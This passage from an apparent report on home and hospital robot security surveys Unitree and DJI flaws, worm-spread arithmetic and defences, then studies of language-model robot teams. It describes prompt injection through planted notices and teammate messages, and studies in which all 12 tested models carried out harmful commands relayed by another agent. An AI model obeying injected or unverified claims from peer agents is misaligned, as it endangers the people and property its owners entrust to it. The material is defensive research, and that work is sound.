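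Laflamme also tested whether the attack could spread between two G1 robots in one room. Once compromised, the first could attack the second automatically. This goes further than the published UniPwn demonstration, but it is only one step from one robot to another. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) says that the infection could continue from robot to robot indefinitely. That is a reasonable inference about the software, but the test didn't include the walls, flat batteries and mixed firmware versions of a real fleet.

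Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published, so the attack as he demonstrated it no longer works. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The check doesn't revoke keys the server had already given out, so after a flaw of this kind a maker should also replace the keys.

It is less clear whether the robots themselves are safe. The day after the disclosure, The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware version that fixed either flaw. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), published on 2 September, reports that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but hadn't said whether public firmware contained them. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a "machine uprising"*, however, reports that Unitree released initial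 updates and paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward, and advises owners to update immediately. Updating is sensible, but the newest version may not fix the flaws.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* lists G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 as vulnerable to UniPwn. According to Xakep, Laflamme says UniBLEed affects versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. If both ranges are right, a G1 owner who updated to the first version without UniPwn installed one with UniBLEed.

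It is also unclear whether the ordinary G1 is affected. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, and the official records name the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model. Paganini and Novel Bits write that the attack works on any G1, but The Hacker News treats this as unconfirmed for models other than the EDU. Until Unitree clarifies this, it is safer for owners of either model to assume that their robot is affected.

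### Nearly 7,000 vacuums behind one server

An attacker must be near a robot to attack it over Bluetooth, but can exploit a flaw in the manufacturer's servers from any country.

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Fortune (2026) reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that identified him as its owner. The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched live video from strangers' homes, switched on microphones and compiled floor plans. The token also gave him access to the vacuums' status data, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*.

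The server had checked who Azdoufal was (authentication) but not what he was allowed to see (authorisation). DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to DJI's message broker, the program that passes messages between the vacuums and the cloud. The broker had no access rules for individual devices, so any customer with a valid login could read every other customer's messages.

Encrypting the connection would not have helped, because the server itself was passing on the data. Separate tokens did not help either, because Azdoufal was using his own token, which he had obtained from his own vacuum.

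Azdoufal took his findings to the technology news site The Verge, which contacted DJI. The company released updates, but TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported at the time that the repair was incomplete. One remaining flaw let people view a vacuum's video without its security PIN, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. SlashGear adds that Azdoufal was told of a $30,000 reward. DJI confirmed that it had paid a researcher but did not say whom or for which discovery.

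Unitree's servers had a comparable weakness. At the 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented an audit of Unitree's robots. According to the congress programme, a flaw in the cloud management service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Thinkst's *Skynet Starter Kit*, a catalogue entry for the same talk, reports that this worked on any Unitree robot and that the results included live video and control of the speaker. The team also got in through Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi and a longer-range radio called LoRa, and by giving the robot's language model a single sentence.

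Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that Unitree's older Go1 robot dog came with an apparent backdoor, a hidden means of access. Two researchers found that it would let anyone spy on customers around the world. It isn't known whether Unitree intended this. Makris, who found the backdoor, told IEEE Spectrum that deliberate flaws and sloppy development would be equally bad.

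### Commands and updates accepted without proof

Inside a robot, separate programs for the camera, the planner and the legs constantly exchange messages. Many robots use DDS (Data Distribution Service) for this, which can also carry messages between robots. If DDS doesn't check where messages come from, any device that reaches the network can issue commands.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes such a flaw in Unitree's Go2. In firmware version 1.1.7, the part of the robot that runs customers' programs accepted them over DDS without authentication and ran them as root. In version 1.1.11, Laflamme and a fellow researcher reached the same part by altering the ready-made actions stored in the owner's phone app. In both cases their code stayed on the robot and ran when someone pressed a button on its hand controller. Blocking one route to a program with too many privileges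 may therefore leave another open, so it is safer to reduce what the program can do.

Software updates are an even more powerful route, since their purpose is to replace the robot's software. In February 2026, AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) disclosed that Unitree encrypted its update files with key material that outsiders could obtain, so someone could alter an update and the robot would still accept it. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that the problem appeared to affect all of Unitree's products at the time. AHA!'s severity rating assumes that an attack requires local access and some action by a user, which makes the flaw harder to exploit than the Bluetooth ones. It is therefore unsuited to spreading automatically by itself, but it is a risk for anyone who downloads firmware from an unofficial site or buys a used robot.

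### When an infection grows

None of these reports describes a malicious infection that has spread from robot to robot. The published evidence is the researchers' analysis of UniPwn and Laflamme's test with two robots. Whether a real outbreak would grow depends on how many robots each infected one goes on to infect, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number:

*R* = *n* × *v* × *s*

Here *n* is the number of robots that come within range of an infected one, *v* is the share of them that are vulnerable, and *s* is the chance that an attack on a vulnerable robot succeeds. For example, if 5 robots come within range of each infected one, 60% of them are vulnerable, and half of the attacks on vulnerable robots succeed, each infected robot infects 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 others on average.

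When *R* is above 1, the infection tends to grow. If every infected robot meets 5 new ones, *R* is 1.5, and the tenth round of infections adds about 58 robots, bringing the total to about 171. If the owner patches half of the vulnerable robots, *R* falls to 0.75 and the infection dies out after reaching an average of 4 robots, including the first. Patching just over a third of the vulnerable robots would be enough to stop the growth, because patching exactly a third lowers *R* to 1.5 × ⅔ = 1.

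This result is fragile because it assumes that each robot attacks each neighbour only once, whereas software can try again. With three independent attempts, the chance of success rises from 50% to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³), and patching half of the vulnerable robots is no longer enough.

| Invented fleet | In range (*n*) | Vulnerable (*v*) | Success (*s*) | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches, one attempt | 5 | 60% | 50% | 1.5 |
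| Half of the vulnerable robots patched | 5 | 30% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Half patched, three attempts | 5 | 30% | 87.5% | 1.3 |
| Half patched, three attempts, robots parked farther apart | 3 | 30% | 87.5% | 0.8 |

An owner should therefore treat the success rate from a short test as a lower limit. If the attempts continue all night in a shared charging room, *s* may approach 1.

The number of robots in range also changes as they move. Six robots that always charge in the same room can infect only each other, so the outbreak ends there even if *R* starts well above 1. A delivery robot that passes dozens of others on the pavement could carry an infection from one owner's fleet to another's. A robot vacuum in a detached house may have no other robot of its brand in radio range, while one in a block of flats might have several in neighbouring flats.

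Even with *R* at 1.5, about a third of outbreaks in this model die out because the first few robots happen to infect no others. An infection that stops early is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is safe. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* similarly noted that the real spread of UniPwn would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots.

Patches work best before a robot becomes infected. Makris warned in IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could hide a program in a robot's start-up routine and secretly block new firmware. The robot might then report a successful update while still infected. Its owner would need to reinstall the software without relying on the robot's own report.

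The formula doesn't apply to a case like the DJI Romo, where no vacuum had to infect another because the server was already connected to all of them. Patching half the vacuums would have protected nobody, because the server would still have lacked the necessary check. A fleet owner worried about rapid spread should probably ask about the maker's servers before asking about Bluetooth.

### What each protection would have stopped

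The table compares six protections with the cases above, listed in the order a buyer should ask about them. The maker has to provide the first three, the fourth depends on both maker and operator, and the owner can arrange the last two. The comparisons are judgements based on the published flaws, because nobody has rerun the attacks with each protection in place.

| Protection | Would have stopped or limited | Would not have stopped |
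|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each robot | UniPwn's access to a whole product line | The DJI Romo flaw; UniBLEed over Bluetooth, where robots already had their own keys |
| Server checks on every request | The DJI Romo flaw; UniBLEed's theft of keys | UniPwn; UniBLEed from the local network |
| Signed updates | Altered Unitree updates | Flaws in genuine software |
| Authenticated, encrypted robot messaging | Unauthenticated commands to the Go2 | The altered actions in the Go2 owner's app |
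| A separate network | Attacks from other devices in the home | Bluetooth attacks and server flaws |
| A mix of makers | Spread of one flaw through the whole fleet | The first infection |

### Keys and server checks

Giving each robot its own key limits the damage when an attacker takes one apart, because the key inside opens only that robot. The manufacturer can also cancel the key if somebody steals the robot. But the key has to stay secret everywhere, including on the manufacturer's servers, and that was the weak point in UniBLEed. Separate keys also don't make the software behind them safe. If Unitree had given every robot its own key but left the rest of UniPwn unfixed, a former owner or anyone else with one robot's key could still have taken over that robot.

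Manufacturers could also add a button that someone has to press before the robot accepts new Wi-Fi settings. Husqvarna's mowers already need a person beside them to restart after an emergency stop. A similar rule for radio set-up would make it much harder for malware to spread automatically, since an infected robot dog would need someone to press the button on the next robot. The button would protect only the set-up step, and an attacker could still get in through a flaw in the code that runs before the button check.

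For every request, the server must check who is asking, which robot the request concerns, and whether that person may do this with that robot. A login proves only who is asking. In the invented flat, the owner may see the humanoid's camera images, a cleaner may start the vacuum but not see its map, and a neighbour may do neither. The server should also either refuse requests for "all robots" or limit them to the robots that the account may use, which DJI's broker did not do.

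A buyer can't see these checks from outside and shouldn't test them on other people's robots, but can run a simple trial with two accounts and two robots of their own. If either account shows a robot that nobody has shared with it, the server's checks have failed. The owner of a larger fleet can ask the maker for an independent audit of its servers as well as the robot, and for a contact address where researchers can report flaws.

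### Signed updates

Encryption keeps an update secret but doesn't prove who made it. If the robots hold the same key that the maker uses to encrypt updates, anyone who extracts it can produce a file that looks genuine. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The maker signs each update with a private key that never leaves its own systems, and the robots check the signature with a matching public key. Someone who takes a robot apart finds only the public key, which can't create signatures.

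Signed updates would have prevented the altered firmware that AHA! described, as long as the private key stayed secret. UniPwn would still have been possible, because the flawed software was Unitree's own and would have carried a valid signature. An attacker with root access might also switch off the signature check. The robot therefore needs to check its software again each time it starts, using a part of the hardware that ordinary programs can't change. This would detect the kind of program that Makris feared could be hidden in the start-up routine.

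An attacker could install an old update with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid, and then exploit the flaw. The robot should therefore refuse versions that the maker has marked as unsafe. This conflicts with the advice to keep the previous version so that a robot can recover from a faulty update. A reasonable compromise is to keep one earlier version for recovery and delete it once it is known to contain a serious security flaw.

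### Secured messages in ROS 2

ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is a free set of tools that many builders use to connect a robot's programs. It usually sends messages over DDS (Data Distribution Service) and can use the DDS security extensions. When these are on, each program or group of programs has a certificate that proves its identity and a signed list of the kinds of message it may send or receive. For example, the list could let a camera program publish images but not send commands to the motors. The system can also encrypt the messages.

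This set-up would probably have blocked the unauthenticated commands to the Go2, because a laptop without a certificate couldn't have sent them. But ROS 2 leaves security off by default, so a builder has to switch it on, create the certificates and write the permissions. A builder in a hurry may give every program permission to do everything. That still keeps out anyone without a certificate, but an attacker who takes over the camera program can then drive the robot.

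It is also hard to withdraw access. If a hospital retires or loses a cart, its certificate and permissions may stay valid until they expire, unless the operator can tell the other carts to reject them. Short expiry dates help, but carts that can't renew their certificates during a server outage will stop accepting each other's messages. A lifetime of a few weeks, with renewal every few days, would limit how long a lost cart keeps its access while leaving the other carts time to renew after an outage.

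Even a perfect configuration protects only the connection. A compromised cart still has a valid certificate, so the other carts have to check its reports as carefully as before.

### Separate networks and different makers

Most home routers can create a second Wi-Fi network for guests. If the robots use it, an infected laptop on the main network can't normally reach them, and a compromised robot can't reach the laptop. A guest network would have limited the network route in UniBLEed and the open messaging on the Go2. It would not have protected the DJI Romo, whose data reached strangers through the internet connection the vacuum needed for its app.

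Isolating the robot on its own Wi-Fi network also fails if an attacker can change the robot's Wi-Fi settings. Xakep reports that in Laflamme's Bluetooth attack, the robot left its usual network and joined one he controlled. Mayoral-Vilches therefore recommends both isolating Unitree's robots on a separate Wi-Fi network and switching off their Bluetooth. He adds that owners would have to hack the robot to secure it properly, so changing a setting isn't always enough. Buyers should ask before paying whether Bluetooth can be turned off after set-up.

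Guest networks often prevent the devices on them from reaching each other. This improves security, but the vacuum and the mop in the invented flat could then no longer message each other directly and would have to coordinate through their vendor clouds. An owner who wants local coordination needs a network for the robots alone, with rules that allow only the necessary connections. A hospital's IT department can set this up for each group of carts. In a home, even just keeping the robots on a separate network from the computers helps.

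Using robots from several makers reduces the number that one flaw can affect, provided their software differs. If half of the robots in the invented fleet came from a second maker with different software, each infected robot would have 2.5 suitable targets in range instead of 5, and *R* would fall from 1.5 to 0.75. Patching half of the vulnerable robots would have the same effect. Robots with different brand names or body types can still run the same software. For example, the four-legged Go2 and B2 share firmware with the two-legged G1 and H1.

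The drawback is that each additional maker brings its own servers, app and updates. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two makers independently has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. Compared with using one maker, using both lowers the chance that flaws affect the whole fleet from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance that they affect at least some of the robots from 10% to 19%. This can be worthwhile for hospital carts, because half a fleet can still deliver medicines. In a home where any one camera can film the whole living room, a second maker mainly gives an intruder a second system to attack, so one well-secured brand is probably the better choice.

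## Checking what language-model robots tell each other

Encryption and signatures protect a message between two hospital carts, but they don't show where its content came from. If a visitor tells a cart that a locked storeroom is now open to all robots, and the cart's planner accepts this, the cart encrypts and signs the claim like any other.

The risk is greatest when the planner is a language model, because a teammate's message goes into the same input as the model's own instructions, and rules like W-MSR don't work on sentences. The evidence on how harmful messages spread comes from simulated robots and, in part, from software agents without bodies.

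### Why a teammate's request can succeed where a stranger's fails

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but whether a model refuses can depend on who seems to be asking. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes tests of 12 models working as software agents, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 12 carried out a harmful command that came from another agent, including models that had refused the same command when it came from a user or appeared in a document.

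Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate permissions uses them on behalf of someone who has none. In a fleet, the deputy is the entry robot, the only one an outsider can reach. A humanoid at a hospital's reception has to listen to strangers, and the carts have to act on its messages. A cart might refuse a stranger's instruction to leave its ward but accept it as a routine update from the humanoid.

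Robots can also influence each other without exchanging messages if one model plans for all of them. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested this in a simulated household kitchen, where GPT-4o-mini chose every robot's next action in a single call. They added an unauthorised instruction to one robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice in the room. When only the first of two robots received the instruction, the second still carried out unauthorised actions in all five runs. When only the second received it, the first stayed on task every time. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which the prompt lists the robots.

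The robot that received the text mostly kept working normally, averaging 0.6 unauthorised actions per run compared with 2.0 for its teammate. An operator who inspected only the robot that misbehaved more would therefore miss the one that received the text. The team finished its assigned job in three of the five runs, so checking only whether the work was done would not have revealed the problem in those runs.

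Giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The robots still shared a memory and a list of subtasks. The exact percentages mean little with five runs per condition and a small model, but separate calls seem a sensible default for a household planner.

### How far one exposed robot's influence spread

In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated three teams of robots in which each robot had its own language model and exchanged messages with the others. Warehouse patrol robots had to stay in their assigned zones, hospital robots had to respect privacy when using their cameras, and an escort team had to keep formation around a robot with dangerous cargo. The attacker could talk to only one robot in each team.

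The study, published in May, uses three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- **Obedience** is the share of the outsider's accepted inputs that the entry robot then acted on.
- **Infectiousness** is the extent to which unsafe behaviour reached the other robots.
- **Stealthiness** is the share of all messages that the robots sent each other, as opposed to those the outsider sent.

The names "obedience" and "stealthiness" can be misleading. A robot that accepts one request in ten and acts on it has an obedience score of 1, because the nine it rejected don't count. The stealthiness score rises when robots exchange more messages, whether or not a person watching them would notice anything.

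Infectiousness is an average over all robots except the entry robot:

*C* = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σᵢ *s*ᵢ/*Z*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of robots, *s*ᵢ is the score for the unsafe acts that robot *i* committed, and *Z*ᵢ is the highest score it could reach in its role. An unsafe act counts for more if the influence came through other robots than if it came directly from the entry robot. Suppose a team has three robots besides the entry robot, and each could commit one unsafe act. One commits it after a relayed message (weight 1), one commits it after a message from the entry robot (an invented weight of 0.5), and one behaves correctly. Infectiousness is then (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5, although two of the three robots misbehaved.

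Huang and colleagues counted 832 unsafe events. The entry robot triggered 320 of them directly, and the other 512 (61.5%) came from messages that other robots forwarded. In 44.2% of the events, the influence had travelled at least three steps from robot to robot, and in 10.3% at least five. Switching off the entry robot after its first unsafe act would therefore probably be too late, because its teammates would already be repeating the claim.

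The table shows the results for the warehouse patrol. The security score, from 0 to 100, comes from a separate test of how well a single robot resists harmful requests.

| Model | Security score | Obedience | Infectiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

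GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, had a perfect security score but an infectiousness of 0.62. Kimi K2 had the lowest infectiousness but one of the weaker security scores. The study tested only five models on one task, so it can't establish how security and infectiousness relate in general, but it does show that a good security score for one robot doesn't guarantee that a team will be secure. A buyer who sees a maker's safety score should ask whether the test included messages from other robots.

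### Peer dialogue and central planning compared

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed this up in August with *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, which used five tasks and three models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B). The paper compared three ways of organising a team that Chen and colleagues had tested for performance in 2023: peers, peers with a central first plan, and a central planner that revises its plan after feedback from the robots. It also distinguished outside attackers, who can only talk to the entry robot, from insiders, who already control one robot and send messages in its name.

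Each task had a list of unsafe acts the robots could commit, such as one boundary crossing per patrol robot. Each act that occurred received a score equal to its severity times a weight that grew with the number of steps the claim had travelled. The spread is the total score divided by the number of acts on the list. It can exceed 1 because of the weights, and it reached 1.5 when an insider attacked the hospital team.

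Comparing the average spread for peers (0.895) with that for the central planner with feedback (0.344) is unfair to peers, because the groups had different tasks. The peers worked on the patrol, hospital and escort tasks from the May study. The other two organisations worked on a patrol by six ground robots and three drones, and on a task in which eight robots had to hand items to the right carriers. Only these two organisations are directly comparable. The table gives their averages over both tasks and all three models, calculated from the published results.

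| Attacker and prompt | Peers with a central first plan | Central planner with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, with safety instructions | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Outsider, without safety instructions | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Insider, with safety instructions | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Insider, without safety instructions | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.34 |

The central planner with feedback did better in every row. Its advantage was greatest against outsiders, whose claims had to get past both the entry robot and the planner. When the prompt included safety instructions, an outsider's claim got through the entry robot and influenced the rest of the team in 45.5% of attempts with a central first plan and 30.4% with a feedback planner. The feedback planner also completed the most work in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so a fleet owner doesn't have to choose between safety and performance in this case.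 But neither attacker could take over the planner, which would probably do more harm than taking over any single robot.

False messages also had less effect when the task itself required evidence. When an insider sent false feedback to the central planner during the patrol, at least 87.7% of the messages led to an action or a further message. The figure was at most 45.4% in the handover task, where the robots could inspect items and carriers, and a handover required matching information about both.

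### What safety instructions in the prompt can do

The simplest protection is a set of safety rules in each robot's prompt, such as an order to stay in its zone. Huang and colleagues ran the August tests with and without these rules. The rules raised the average security score from 65.52 to 91.35 and barely changed the score for ordinary tasks, which was 88.45 without them and 88.89 with them.

They reduced the spread much less, by 25% for outsiders (from 0.645 to 0.484) and 30% for insiders (from 0.878 to 0.618). One reason is that a robot needs facts to apply a rule. Suppose a patrol robot has to stay in zone A, and a teammate reports that the supervisor has extended zone A to the loading bay. The robot can then drive into the loading bay believing that it is following its rule.

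GPT-4o's results for the warehouse patrol show that the security score is a poor measure of how far an attack spreads. The model scored 100 both with and without the safety rules, but when an outsider attacked the team, the spread was 0.27 with the rules and 1.00 without them. Safety instructions are therefore worth having even if a test of one robot finds no benefit, but they can't replace a check on the facts that robots report.

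### Evidence and authority for each message

Liu and colleagues argue that before a robot acts on a teammate's claim, it should establish who made the claim, whether that robot has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. Authority is easy to overlook. For example, a robot vacuum may be a reliable source on whether the hall is clean but lack the authority to say that the owner has allowed filming in the bedroom.

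In the invented flat, the rules could look like this. They are suggestions, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Claim | Who may make it | Evidence needed | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The kitchen floor is wet" | Any robot | A recent picture or moisture reading | The vacuum stays out until a robot checks |
| "The kitchen floor is dry" | The planner | A recent moisture reading | The vacuum stays out |
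| "The hall is finished" | The robot that cleaned it | Its record of where it drove | The hall stays on the list |
| "The camera may film in the bedroom" | The owner | A setting in the owner's app | The camera stays off |

A claim that makes a robot more careful, such as a warning about the wet floor, needs less evidence than one that removes a restriction. For example, a false report that the owner had given permission would let the humanoid film a person in bed.

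Huang and colleagues suggest that every message should include the kind of claim being made, where it came from, the evidence for it, who authorised it, what it applies to and how recent it is. The sender's name alone is not enough, because the entry robot can turn "a visitor told me the storeroom is open" into "the storeroom is open" when it passes the message on.

The robots also have to keep this information in memory. Liu and colleagues warn that a model may later retrieve a false claim as if it were experience, and that automatic summaries can make the claim more permanent. If a summary drops the words "unconfirmed" and "from a visitor", a message that was harmless when it arrived could mislead the planner days later. Only 2 of the 58 attack studies in their survey deal with memory and similar stored context.

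### The verification gate, step by step

Huang and colleagues turned part of this into a program called the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate. It sits between the sender of a message and the planner that will read it. Suppose hospital cart A sends cart B an invented message: "The pharmacist has approved it. Give the medicine box to cart C." The gate would process it as follows:

1. It intercepts the message before B's planner reads it, along with details such as the sender.
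2. It identifies the type of claim. This one reports an approval. Others might report a finished job, a clear area or something a robot has observed.
3. It looks for evidence, such as the result of a robot's own inspection or a verified record from the planner.
4. It gives the claim one of four labels: verified, contradictory, requires a local check, or unverified.
5. It delivers the message. A verified message stays as it was, and any other gets a warning in front that the claim is not conclusive evidence.

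In the example, the label would depend on what the gate finds.

| What the gate finds | Label | What B's planner reads |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's record approves a handover to C | Verified | The original message |
| The record names cart D instead | Contradictory | A warning and the message |
| No record yet, but B can scan the label on the box | Requires a local check | A warning and the message |
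| No record and nothing B could inspect | Unverified | A warning and the message |

In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, the gate never blocks a message. B's planner receives the warning but still makes the decision, and if it ignores the warning, B hands over the box. In a hospital, ordinary software should therefore also keep the box locked until the pharmacy's record contains the approval, whatever the language model decides.

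Unlike the gate, Bin Khalid and Min's Verify-Adapt-Hold method limits detours after a planner has accepted a false obstacle report. A fleet could use both, with the gate to label the report and Verify-Adapt-Hold to choose which robot should go and check it.

### What the gate achieved

Huang and colleagues tested the gate with Qwen3. They used one task for each way of organising the team and included safety instructions in every prompt. The table shows how often the tests ended in a violation.

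| Team and task | Attacker | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers, warehouse patrol | Outsider | 93.3% | 44.4% |
| Peers, warehouse patrol | Insider | 100.0% | 55.6% |
| Peers with a central first plan, ground and air patrol | Outsider | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Peers with a central first plan, ground and air patrol | Insider | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Central planner with feedback, item handover | Outsider | 33.3% | 11.1% |
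| Central planner with feedback, item handover | Insider | 38.9% | 16.7% |
| Average | | 70.0% | 36.6% |

The gate roughly halved the violation rate overall and lowered it in every case. This is a good result for a warning label, but an insider among peers still succeeded more than half the time. Each figure comes from only three runs, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance.

In the peer patrol, robots mentioned the false claims more often with the gate than without it. When an insider attacked, the share rose from 0% to 38.9%, even though violations fell. Huang and colleagues think the robots were repeating the claim together with its warning. Anyone who monitors a fleet by searching its messages for suspicious claims should therefore check whether the robots are acting on them or only reporting them.

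A fleet can also record how often each sender's messages fail a check. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes a system that does this for software agents answering questions. The system filtered messages and removed any agent that had broken the rules in more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. In one setting, the attack's success rate fell from 90.3% to 1.8%. In runs without an attack, the system never removed an honest agent.

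Such a record works well against an agent that sends bad messages constantly, but one that is usually honest would stay below the limit. A fleet could also remove honest robots if it counted every missing proof as a violation. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the gate labelled only 92 of 610 messages as verified and put a warning on the other 85%. Many of the messages with warnings were part of the attack, but others may only have lacked evidence.

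### What checking costs

Checking a robot's report often means sending another robot, which then can't do its own work. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested how much language-model robots check when nobody tells them how much is enough. Four simulated robots had to measure 36 places and could take 14 measurements each, or 56 in total. Measuring each place once left 20 measurements for checking each other's reports.

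The robots ran Qwen3-8B, which had been told that a teammate might be compromised. In tests where every robot was honest, the team re-checked 72% of the reports from the robot with the fewest links, while a team that followed a fixed script re-checked 35%. Applying the 72% rate to all 36 places would have required about 26 extra measurements, six more than the language-model robots had to spare.

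More checking limits the damage a false report can cause, but the amount of checking the language model did was hard to predict. As the observed robot got more links, the share of re-checked reports rose steadily with the script, but with the language model it rose to 84% and then fell to 72%. Giving the robots a fixed budget for checks is therefore safer than letting each model decide as it goes.

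Anand and Pappas also calculate how large this budget should be. Suppose the team stops accepting new reports at a fixed time and its robots then check the remaining unconfirmed ones at random. The chance that a teammate in direct contact with the sender checks a given report is at least

1 − exp(−Σⱼ *R*ⱼ/*E*ⱼ)

Here *R*ⱼ is the number of checks that teammate *j* has reserved, and *E*ⱼ is the largest number of unconfirmed reports it chooses from. If two teammates each reserve five checks and choose from ten reports, the sum is 5/10 + 5/10 = 1, and the chance is at least 63%. A household should save its checks for reports such as "stairs clear" when the humanoid is about to carry laundry down, instead of choosing checks at random.

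### When the gate is too strict

A gate that blocks messages instead of labelling them would stop more attacks, but it would also stop honest robots from doing some useful work. The tests of the gate didn't measure how much.

In an invented example, a hospital's carts send 1,000 messages a day, two of them false. The gate blocks 90% of the false messages and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. On average, it blocks about 50 true messages and fewer than two false ones a day. If a cart or a nurse needs three minutes to clear up each case, the work takes about two and a half hours a day. Staff who find that almost every alarm is mistaken may also start approving blocked messages without checking them.

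Attackers can exploit a robot's caution. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that use safety-related content to make a robot stop or refuse repeatedly. In the flat, the vacuum could receive a stream of false reports that the kitchen floor is wet. It should obey the first one. After several false reports, the planner should ask the owner to inspect the sender, and the vacuum should rely on its own sensor if it has one.

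The gate can delay a medicine handover for a few seconds while a program searches the pharmacy's records, but it shouldn't delay urgent warnings, such as one that a child is standing behind the cart. Those should go straight to the software that controls the brakes, and the gate can check them after the cart has stopped.

### From simulated teams to real robots

All the robot results on harmful messages come from simulations with small teams. Huang and colleagues used teams of at most nine members in their two studies. They list tests on real robots as future work, and point out that real fleets also have noisy sensors, network delays and people who intervene. These conditions could make harmful messages less or more effective. A nurse may stop a cart that leaves its ward, but a robot with a poor camera image may rely more on what its teammates report.

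The first step of such an attack has worked on real hardware, in an audit of Unitree's robots that included an attack through the language model. The audit doesn't show whether the influence would then spread through a team's ordinary messages. Huang and colleagues studied that step in simulation.

Most of the models tested in the two studies are old. The May study included GPT-5.1, but the August study used only GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3. Neither included gpt-6.1-sol or opus-5.5, the models that coordinated simulated robot arms best in RoboTeam. Newer models may be better at recognising an unsupported claim, but they may also carry out a false instruction more competently once they accept it. Robots on sale don't necessarily run the newest models, though. Unitree's technical staff told Huang and colleagues that the Go2 Air robot dogs the company sells in China use Qwen3.

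Few researchers have worked on this problem. Liu and colleagues discuss only four studies of attacks through messages between robots, and Huang's group wrote two of them. A hospital can gather some evidence about its own fleet by using a harmless false claim. For example, staff could tell the reception robot that an empty corridor is closed, then count how many carts change their route before any cart has checked the corridor.

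## Sharing training data and learned updates between robots

A bad recording in the training data can do more lasting harm than a false message, which misleads a fleet until someone corrects it. The recording can change how every robot of the same model behaves, even those that never exchanged a message with the robot that made it. Training is also one of the main reasons makers want pictures from customers' homes. Most of what outsiders know about how companies use these pictures comes from the companies themselves. The evidence on planted data comes from experiments with robot arms, not from household fleets.

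### How one robot's recording reaches the others

Suppose a humanoid can't put a wine glass into a cupboard with a sliding door. In this invented example, fleet learning turns the failure into a skill for every robot of the same model:

1. A remote operator guides the robot through the job. The robot records its camera images, the positions of its joints, its movements and the instruction "put the glass away".
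2. The robot uploads the recording to the vendor cloud, perhaps while it charges.
3. Staff or contractors label the recording. They might outline the glass in the pictures and note whether it broke.
4. The company adds the recording to thousands of others and trains the model to reproduce the recorded movements.
5. The company tests the new model and sends it to every robot, preferably in stages.

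The training step is often a form of imitation learning. In its simplest version, the company looks for the parameters *θ* (the model's adjustable numbers) that bring the model's movements as close as possible to the recorded ones:

*θ*\* = arg min Σ ‖*a* − *π*(*o*, *u*; *θ*)‖²

Here *o* stands for the images and joint positions, *u* for the instruction and *a* for the recorded movement. *π*(*o*, *u*; *θ*) is the movement the model would make. The sum covers every moment of every recording. The operators' movements serve as the correct answers, so if operators tend to carry knives point up, the model learns to do the same.

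The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) describes this cycle for AIR, a wheeled humanoid for factories. An operator controls the robot at the start of each new job, and the company records every run. AIR can typically do the job itself within a month, and other robots can then use what it has learned.

A robot can use a trained model without sending images elsewhere. 1X (2026) announced that the computer inside its NEO humanoid would handle perception, reasoning and safety-critical functions without heavy use of the cloud. But to train one model on recordings from many homes, a company normally has to collect those recordings.

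### What makers collect and what owners can refuse

1X employees can remotely guide the company's NEO robot through chores, and 1X uses these sessions as training data. SMARTmania reports that every session improves the model that all NEOs run on. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the employee can see and hear the inside of the home during a session. Owners who don't want an employee looking in can steer the robot themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

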